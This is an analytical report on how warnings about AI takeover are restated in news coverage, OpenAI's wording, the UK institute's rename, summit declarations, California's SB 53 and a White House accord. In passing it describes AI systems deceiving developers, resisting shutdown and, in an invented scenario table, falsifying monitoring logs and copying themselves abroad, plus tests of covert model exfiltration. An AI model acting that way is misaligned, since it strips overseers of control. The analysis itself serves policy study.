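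They also counted mentions of artificial general intelligence, which appeared in about 1.9 per cent of AI articles in both periods. Because news sites published so much more about AI in the second period, the number of articles mentioning the idea rose from 15 to 100, and an ordinary newspaper reader would have come across it much more often. This may help to explain why talk of superintelligence seemed to be everywhere in 2023.

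### Whom journalists quote

The most cited finding about sources comes from the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Rasmus Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33 per cent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The Reuters Institute's *Academic Sourcing in News Coverage of AI* (2019) puts the academics' share at around 17 per cent.

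More recent evidence is indirect. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of leadership frames, which software detects from words such as "CEO", rose after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened industry's dominance. But they did not record who was speaking, and the leadership frame also covers presidents and legislators. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos did not count sources in either of their 2025 studies. In the 27-country study, they mention technology companies' influence only as one possible reason coverage was so similar around the world. The 2018 figures should therefore not be used to describe the press today.

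A new count of industry sources would also be harder to interpret, because industry could still supply a third of the sources while saying something quite different. In 2018 the typical complaint was that companies exaggerated how useful their products were. Since then, executives have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and employees have resigned and issued public warnings.

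### The word "safety" in OpenAI's own texts

Some changes in wording begin inside AI companies, before journalists are involved. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked 75 concepts across 424 website articles and 180 research publications that OpenAI released between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the web articles contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the website used "safe" and "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times.

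The researchers also used software to group phrases with similar meanings. On the website, phrases about governance, security and transparency were grouped with phrases about safety. The researchers call safety a "gravitational hub" that absorbs neighbouring concerns. These subjects were more separate in the research publications, so OpenAI used the broader sense of "safety" mainly when it addressed the general public.

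The word closest to the takeover warning is "alignment", the opposite of misalignment. In 2022 it appeared 57 times on OpenAI's website, compared with 64 times for "safe" and "safety" combined. In 2024 it appeared 40 times, about once for every 17 uses of the other two. OpenAI also changed the label on *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post, from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". Since OpenAI also writes about child safety, a reader can't tell from that label whether a post concerns AI systems that escape human control. This resembles what Haslam called concept creep, although a company that sells products to millions of people has more kinds of safety to write about than a small laboratory.

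The figures are yearly totals, so part of the increase may be due to OpenAI publishing more. Keyword counts can also mislead. "Policy" peaked on the website in 2017 with 143 uses, mostly because researchers use the word for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by examining whole phrases.

The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", or using ethics to protect its reputation. OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics, so the term fits poorly unless the company now uses "safety" for the same purpose. Word counts also can't show how OpenAI tests its models, and the researchers themselves recommend comparing companies' statements with their practices.

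### Does existential risk dominate the news?

Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic". Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists tend to put speculative claims about extinction first, which diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination, inequality and AI's energy use.

The 27-country study contradicts the claim if "dominate" means that most coverage of AI risks is about extinction. For every article that mentioned an existential risk, seven mentioned a societal one. Even if GPT-4o had missed half the articles on existential risk, there would still be far fewer of them than articles on societal or legal harms. Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case on environmental risks, which appeared in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk.

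She could also answer that her point is about prominence. A count gives a front-page headline the same weight as a sentence near the end of a long article, and Allaham and colleagues did not measure placement or readership. They also did not test whether articles about extinction displace articles about other harms, which would require tracking both over time to see whether one falls when the other rises.

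The two international samples end in October 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation. In Ryazanov and colleagues' data, the share of articles with danger frames rose by seven percentage points from one half-year to the next. The share of existential risk in the news of September 2026 could therefore be much higher than 7 per cent, and it would be a mistake to cite the older figure as current.

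A percentage also cannot show whether the coverage is excessive. People will judge 7 per cent to be far too low or far too high depending on how likely they think a takeover is.

### What counting categories misses

A study that counts articles by topic can put accurate and inaccurate reports of a takeover argument in the same category. For example, in coverage of *AI 2027*, the Guardian called extinction one possible ending, while Inc presented it as a prediction for April 2027. A coder looking for articles about existential risk would count both.

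Automated coding may also miss irony. GPT-4o was told to summarise all the harms an article described, so a columnist who quoted a prediction of doom to mock it could have produced the same entry as one who believed it. The model was also poor at recognising when there was no harm to report. In the hand-coded sample for the 27-country study, the researchers judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no real harm, and GPT-4o identified only about five of those.

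### How to measure dilution directly

To measure dilution, researchers would have to pair each news report with the warning it describes. They could do it in four steps:

1. List the takeover warnings published during a fixed period, including those that hardly anyone noticed, before looking at any coverage.
2. Collect the news reports that mention each warning and take a random sample of them, along with any press release.
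3. Have at least two coders, working independently, answer the six questions for each text. They should not know which texts belong together, and "not stated" should be a permitted answer.
4. Match each report with its original and classify the differences.

An invented pair might look like this:

| Question | Original warning | News report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acts | An AI agent with goals its developers did not intend | "AI" | Dilution |
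| Route | It falsifies the tests that would reveal its goals | Not stated | Omission |
| Severity | People permanently lose control | "A threat to humanity" | Dilution |
| Likelihood | 3 to 10 per cent | "A 10 per cent chance" | Inflation |
| When | By 2045 | By 2045 | None |
| Remedy | Outsiders should inspect the tests | Governments should pause AI development | Substitution |

This news report is vaguer than the original in some places and more alarming in another, so a single verdict on the whole article would hide most of the changes. The researchers should give a separate rate for each question and count only the pairs in which a change was possible. Suppose they had 400 pairs, each made up of an original and a news report. If the original gave a probability in 150 pairs and the report left it out in 90 of those, the omission rate would be 60 per cent, because the other 250 originals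 gave no probability to omit.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as coverage of warnings about pandemics or job losses, because short articles leave things out whatever the subject. If journalists dropped the probability just as often in that coverage, lack of space would be a better explanation than anything peculiar to AI takeover.

Including press releases would show where a change began. Research on how people describe AI in human terms offers a precedent. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Myra Cheng and others as evidence that news reports add to such language, but they think much of it comes from the original research and from companies' press releases.

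The hardest part might be getting the coders to agree. They might disagree, for example, about whether "a threat to humanity" is vaguer than a permanent loss of control or more dramatic. The two coders in the ChatGPT study agreed on only about 60 to 65 per cent of sentences when they judged how far each one treated AI as human. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this to the coders' training, one as a computer scientist and the other as a social scientist. Coders who fear a takeover and coders who dismiss the idea could differ just as much, so a careful study would employ both and publish how often they agreed on each question.

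## The dispute over the words "AI safety" and "AI security"

Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Takeover is one topic among many if the term includes every harm from AI, but it is near the top of the list if the term means preventing catastrophe. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and critics with quite different worries saw the change as confirming them.

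### Accident and attack

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message, so Alice takes a safety measure by adding a checksum, a number computed from the text that Bob can recompute and compare. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a matching checksum. To stop Eve, Alice needs a security measure, in this case a code that depends on a secret key.

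Under these definitions, takeover is a safety problem because the danger comes from the system's own goals, and stealing a model is a security problem. Misuse, such as a criminal using an unprotected model to help design a virus, is harder to classify because the criminal intends harm but does not attack the AI. Lin and colleagues put misuse where the two fields overlap, while the *International AI Safety Report* includes it under safety. Governments tend to call it security because they are thinking of national security rather than software security. A minister and a computer scientist can therefore both promise to work on "AI security" and mean different things. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security".

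### Every harm or only the worst

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and not otherwise. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A good definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm.
2. Many of those projects, such as testing how models respond to hostile inputs, concern present systems. A definition limited to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude them.
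3. Definitions affect which projects get priority and which experts governments consult, so a narrow one makes people overlook ways to reduce harm.
4. A definition that also admitted research with other aims would leave the field with nothing to unite it.

They conclude that bias, privacy and economic harm belong in AI safety alongside rogue AI, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training texts contain both. Their definition still has limits. For example, it mostly excludes seeking justice for people an algorithm has already harmed.

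People who fear a takeover may object that research on it would lose out in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this research would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces harm more than other work, it will still come first, though they suspect it won't.

This reply assumes that funders can compare the two kinds of work fairly. Researchers can count the people a biased hiring program turns away, but they have no such count for a takeover. The philosophers also compare a community that restricts itself to catastrophes with one that already chooses projects purely by how much harm they would prevent. A wide definition allows people to choose projects that way but does not make them do so.

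### An older field with a newer name

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of published research. They see AI safety as a continuation of engineers' long-standing work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They searched for AI safety research on 1 November 2023, found 2,783 candidates and kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, which includes classifiers that fail on corrupted data. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the least common category, undesirable behaviour.

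The review argues that recent discussion has narrowed this broad field to existential risk, which could cause three problems. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may misunderstand what the field does, and people who doubt the existential risk may resist safety measures in general. The review does not test whether any of these problems has occurred.

Some of the breadth comes from how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robust statistics could qualify. They left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the debate about takeover happened, and most research that was not peer reviewed. But they acknowledge these gaps, and they discarded papers that did not cite a clear need for safe AI as a motive and added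 others by starting from 11 influential works. They have good evidence that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with takeover, but they do not establish what share of all safety research it makes up.

The term "AI safety" has a different history from the work it describes. Lin and colleagues trace the field called "AI safety" to discussions of superintelligence from the mid-2000s onwards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the wider meaning, agree that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase. On this evidence, others later widened the term to cover accidents in ordinary machine learning and then malicious use; people who feared a takeover did not narrow it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are still right that the engineering work came first, so each side can claim to be defending the original meaning.

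### The safety engineers' complaint

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened it. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed formal methods of risk analysis. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should calculate the risks of a technology and leave the public's representatives to decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1 deaths. Engineers also set limits for individual safety functions.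 In the strictest class Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a function may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

A "safety case" is the argument and evidence that a particular system meets such a limit in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the term for claims without a numerical limit or a particular setting, such as the claim that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures. They object that nobody has defined "undermine" precisely enough to test the claim. Defence officials who recognise the vocabulary might then approve a system that would fail the older test. Khlaaf and Myers West add that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk gives companies an excuse to lower the standard.

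Dobbe (2025) supports part of this case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that nobody can design it into an AI model alone. A model that passes every laboratory test could still be dangerous in a hospital where no one has time to check its advice.

Takeover fits awkwardly into this tradition. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of past failures, but they have no such records for an AI system that conceals its goals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents, and that a field defined by engineering methods would exclude theoretical work on whether such agents would seek power. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that an untestable claim is a poor reason to approve a weapon,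 however new the danger. That argument works well against a company trying to sell the weapon, but less well against a researcher who cites the same uncertainty as a reason not to build the system at all.

They are less convincing about who is to blame. They quote the American vice-president, JD Vance, as saying that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and blame this attitude on talk of alignment, which they say has separated the word "safety" from its origins in engineering. But a politician who wants lighter regulation has a reason to dismiss safety whatever the word means.

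### Harm without a culprit

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, feared the opposite, that the language of security would hide the dangers of AI systems themselves. It pointed out that every harm the British government listed when it renamed the institute had a clear perpetrator. An AI system can also cause harm without anyone intending it, and people are likely to delegate more decisions to these systems as they improve. The Center compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe. Most of its examples were malfunctions in water supplies, power grids and financial markets. It came closer to describing takeover when it wrote that AI had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

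A broader meaning of "safety" could also draw attention away from takeover, a worry that Harding and Kirk-Giannini try to answer. OpenAI's website shows how this might happen, since "safety" became far more common there while "alignment" became rarer.

An obvious objection is that the Center judged a research programme by a press release. It conceded that a name change "can be just that". But it could reply, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, that labels influence whom governments consult and what they fund. Its warning was therefore a prediction that can be checked against the institute's later work.

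### What the British government changed

The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope". Security was therefore not a new subject in February 2025, when the government announced the new name in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Other things did change between the two texts:

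| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the institute serves | "the UK and humanity" | British citizens "and those of our allies" |
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, weapons, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of one of four areas for testing | Explicitly excluded |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas for testing | Not mentioned |
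| New team | | Criminal misuse, with the Home Office |

Securitisation theory would predict the change from humanity to citizens and allies. The announcement also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which was not one of the four areas in 2023.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with a new team and the exclusion of bias. The exclusion had a precedent in the UK government's 2023 *AI Safety Summit introduction*, which left bias and misinformation to other international and domestic processes. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was still "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope.

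Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented the change as closer to continuity. The press release had said that protecting national security and citizens would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI, whereas his statement said that this "will continue to be a driving principle". On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that other government programmes would deal with bias. He also cited the *International AI Safety Report* as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

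In the letter, Kyle raised the danger that the announcement had left out. Anyone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that the government had lost interest in that danger, and TechRadar's headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, gave that impression. Kyle may have chosen his words to suit each audience, since he announced the new name at a security conference in Munich and addressed the letter to a parliamentary committee. He may also have been responding to ten days of criticism.

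Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, focused on another part of the announcement, the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the risks of military AI. But she feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. In the same press release, the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic, though that agreement was meant to improve public services and support scientific research.

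### What the institute did next

The institute continued to study loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) discussed in early May, lists six areas of risk. One is autonomous systems, and a team in this area investigates whether AI models can defeat the measures meant to control them and whether they tend to try. The team had built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, the model has to smuggle out the files that make up an AI model while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting it.

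Some of the work on society also remained. Two of the other areas, the effects of widespread AI use and AI systems that manipulate people, overlap with the social impacts listed in 2023, but bias is not one of the six areas.

The agenda partly addresses Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint. The team has adapted methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. These methods do not provide the publicly agreed limit on risk that Khlaaf and Myers West most want. Khlaaf's fear about military systems is harder to check, because the institute says it cannot publish all its methods and aims.

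In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that by February 2026 the total had passed £27 million and the fund was supporting about 60 projects in eight countries. This funding is strong evidence against the prediction that a security institute would neglect faults in AI systems themselves. It is weaker evidence of the British government's own priorities, because £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and other companies and charities also contributed.

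The purpose of the research is now worded differently. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. This translates the takeover warning, since the problem is still the AI system's own behaviour. It also dilutes the warning slightly, because a threat to collective security could be much less severe than a permanent loss of human power.

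The security framing may even have helped work on loss of control. In a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute wrote that models of how loss of control might happen were far less developed than those for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It planned a new team to improve them with help from national security experts, whose knowledge is available only inside government. An institute with "safety" in its name could have consulted the same experts, so the advertisement does not prove that the name made the difference.

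### The American institute and the international network

According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the United States created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a 2024 document quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the institute said its purpose was to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The department told the new centre to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome for American companies. The last duty protects an industry, so the assignment changed along with the name. The instructions alone do not show which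 research the staff stopped doing.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024 to connect these bodies, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name describes the members' methods and leaves out the danger they were set up to study. Governments that disagree about that danger can more easily accept it, as Eisenberg's theory of strategic ambiguity would suggest. Some members still kept "safety" in their own names. The Alignment Project, whose research is led by an institute with "security" in its name, lists Canada's and Australia's AI Safety Institutes among its funders.

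### When a new name changes the work

Renaming an institute is most likely to change its work when ministers also change its staff, budget or permitted subjects. In Britain, ministers removed bias from the institute's list of subjects and added a team on crime. They ordered no such change to its research on loss of control, and researchers continued that work with more money and a different official reason for doing it.

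The official reason can still matter later, because a government that fears for its own nation rather than for humanity may use the same findings to justify speeding up AI development.

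## How laws, summits and official accords restate the risk

Declarations and laws are harder to write than the name of an institute, which binds nobody. Every signatory has to accept a declaration, and a court has to be able to apply a law. These requirements change a takeover warning in different ways.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments wrote that highly capable general-purpose models could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". The declaration identifies the kind of AI involved and how severe the harm could be, but it gives only a loose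 indication of how the harm might happen, and no likelihood or date. The phrase "issues of control" is also vague, and could describe either a takeover or a chatbot that ignores an instruction.

A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the declaration does not mention takeover or everyone's death. The commenter still rated the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and was more impressed by the list of signatories. A UK government press release summarised the same passage but left out the words about alignment, which are the declaration's main indication of why control might fail.

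Six months later, in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a more specific statement. It recognised severe risks from AI systems that could "evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. The *International AI Safety Report* describes much the same abilities. The ministers also wanted proposals by the next summit for thresholds above which a risk would count as severe.

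The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement with no thresholds and no mention of catastrophic harm or loss of control. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The Bletchley text uses the word more than a dozen times.

| | Bletchley (2023) | Seoul ministers (2024) | Paris (2025) |
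|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm named | "serious, even catastrophic" | Severe risks | None |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Systems that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons | Not named, apart from risks to information |
| Main plans | Shared research, testing, policies based on risk | Thresholds for severe risk | A platform for public-interest AI, and monitoring of effects on jobs and energy |
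| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |

Critics complained that the Paris summit had replaced safety with investment. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used it to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. The complaint fits the event better than it fits the summit's statement, which mentions investment only once, in connection with sustainable AI systems. The statement is mostly about access for poorer countries, jobs, energy and the danger that a few companies will dominate the market.

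The organisers justified the wider agenda by citing the urgent need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Senegal and Cambodia both signed, and their governments could reasonably worry more about having no AI industry than about losing control of AI. The Paris statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but left out loss of control. It also reaffirmed a commitment to create a UN scientific panel, which took up that risk in September 2026.

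The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit text, Business Standard reported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Neither government said it refused because the text lacked a passage on loss of control.

The host's priorities are a simpler explanation for the vaguer text than the larger number of signatories. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India, in February 2026, an AI Impact Summit. The lists of countries only partly support the idea that more signatories made the text vaguer. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris, including China, and all of them had already accepted the word "catastrophic". The newcomers may have objected to it, but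 only the drafts could show that. Seoul is also evidence against the idea, because a group almost as large and varied as Bletchley's agreed on a more exact text there.

According to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris text, like those of earlier summits, applies only to civil uses of AI. The AI systems in *AI 2027* gain much of their power by advising generals, so a large part of that story would fall outside all three summit texts.

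### How a takeover becomes a legal definition

A law against "AI takeover" would be useless unless a judge could tell whether a takeover had happened or was about to happen. Legislators therefore look for observable events and set a threshold for each.

State Senator Scott Wiener tried twice to write the risk of AI takeover into California law. His first bill, SB 1047, defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused in one of several ways. One was a model acting with limited human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which was meant to address loss of control directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

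Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, a year later. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
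- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The largest developers must publish their methods for assessing and managing these risks. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to death or injury, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

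An invented takeover, in which nobody dies, shows how the reporting rules would work:

| Step | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training gives an AI agent a goal that its developer did not intend | No, because the rules concern what a model does and not its goals |
| 2. The agent falsifies the logs that its developer uses to monitor it | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
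| 3. It copies itself to servers abroad | Not as loss of control, because nobody is hurt |
| 4. It steals $1.5 billion through thousands of small frauds over two years | Doubtful, because the damage has to come from a single incident |
| 5. Officials and companies trust its advice and hand it control of payments and power grids | No, because nobody is hurt and nothing is stolen |
| 6. People discover that they cannot switch it off, and live under its decisions from then on | No, for the same reason as in step 3 |

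If the agent then killed someone, the developer would have 15 days to inform California's Office of Emergency Services.

The table somewhat understates the law because it leaves out the published plans. In those plans, large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, including the risk that it will circumvent oversight. A company that took this duty seriously would look for steps 2 and 3 before anyone was hurt. But the state would learn of a successful escape through incident reports only if the escape led to injury or involved the kind of deception that must be reported.

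The break-in at Hugging Face falls into the same gap. It caused no known death or injury, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. A lawyer could argue that the clause on deception applies, but the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The code's definition requires no injury, only that people can no longer "reliably" direct or stop a model. The code also lists possible sources of the danger, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. A signatory would therefore have to consider steps 1, 3 and 6 of the invented takeover, which California's incident reports would miss. But the code sets no numerical threshold for "reliably", so two evaluators could disagree about whether people had lost control. Signing is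 voluntary, although companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Dilution or translation

Someone who fears extinction can reasonably say that SB 53 dilutes the warning. Its threshold of fifty deaths is about the toll of a bad train crash. A legislator who read only the definitions would find loss of control listed with extortion and theft, and would not learn that some experts think it could kill everyone.

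Defenders of the law can reply that a low threshold makes a rule stricter. A law covering events that kill more than 50 people includes extinction, and nobody could enforce a law that applied only after extinction. The definition also lets legislators vote for the same text whether they fear a takeover or only a cyberattack on a hospital.

The defenders are right about the number, but they have a weaker case for requiring death or injury. A takeover differs from other disasters in that people cannot get their power back, and nothing in SB 53 measures that. The law fairly restates the warning that an AI system could cause mass casualties, but it dilutes the takeover warning. The EU code keeps more of the original. California could fix much of this by removing a few words, so that developers had to report any lasting loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not someone was hurt. Developers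 would object that they might then have to report harmless malfunctions, and legislators would have to define "lasting".

### The Sherman bill

Official texts can be as strong as the warnings behind them. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, prepared a bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who has criticised the wording of SB 1047 and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The announcement from Sherman's office, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, uses the book's title to summarise the risk. The bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The announcement compares this with the arrival of modern humans among the Neanderthals, for whom "it didn't work out well".

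The announcement is blunt, but it sometimes exaggerates. It makes self-awareness a central part of the danger, which changes the cause, since the standard takeover scenario does not require a conscious system. It mentions AI models "plotting to murder" without explaining that such findings come from artificial tests. It also claims that almost nobody is working on truly catastrophic risks, although the British government's alignment fund already existed when the book came out.

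The bill keeps the severity of the warning from Soares and his co-author, but its remedy is much more modest than the international halt to superintelligence development that they want. It would authorise research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways of detecting and preventing self-preservation, self-replication and similar behaviour. Sherman's office mentions spending "a few million" dollars and considers a pause in AI research unlikely.

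People who reject the warning may also support a research programme. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable that April where Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI would kill us. He then urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research", which is roughly what Sherman's bill would do.

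Sherman could publish his announcement without anyone else's agreement, which probably explains some of its frankness. The Bletchley governments would have had to persuade 28 countries to write that way. A bill that had to win a majority would be a better test of whether blunt language survives in official texts.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes its four undertakings in full, but also lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as signatories. They attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company undertook to:

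1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls as well;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

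The first commitment restates part of the takeover warning. It uses the researchers' word "alignment" and covers what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face two months earlier. But none of the four commitments mentions AI systems that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist being shut down. The companies promised to fix problems but did not say what they would do about a model they could not fix. A promise to withhold or switch off such a model would have been closer to the original warning.

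The signatories also left important details for later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different inspections. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

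Trump described the Accord as "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", which overstates the force of a voluntary one-page document. It could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that companies that break such public commitments could face deceptive-practices claims. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four undertakings as the normal standard of care, even for companies that did not sign.

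### What the White House means by "super intelligence"

On the day of the Accord, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Hindustan Times published the text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Croxton (2026) wrote in Defense One's *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers reserve that term for AI far beyond the best humans. In the order, it covers, for now, the same technologies that a federal statute defines as artificial intelligence. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it covers programs that recommend films.

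Arnold & Porter note that the order does not refer to the Accord, so the order's definition does not settle what the word means in the Accord. The Accord's commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. These models are a much narrower group of systems than the order covers, but a wider group than the researchers' term covers, because a frontier model does not have to exceed people at nearly everything.

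The new usage makes some sentences ambiguous. When a researcher writes "Nobody should build superintelligence until people can control it", the sentence is a warning about a future system. An official who follows the order could read it as a proposal to stop building any AI at all, including film recommendation systems. Similarly, an official who says that America leads the world in super intelligence may mean that American companies sell good software, but a researcher could conclude that somebody has already built the dangerous system that researchers warn about.

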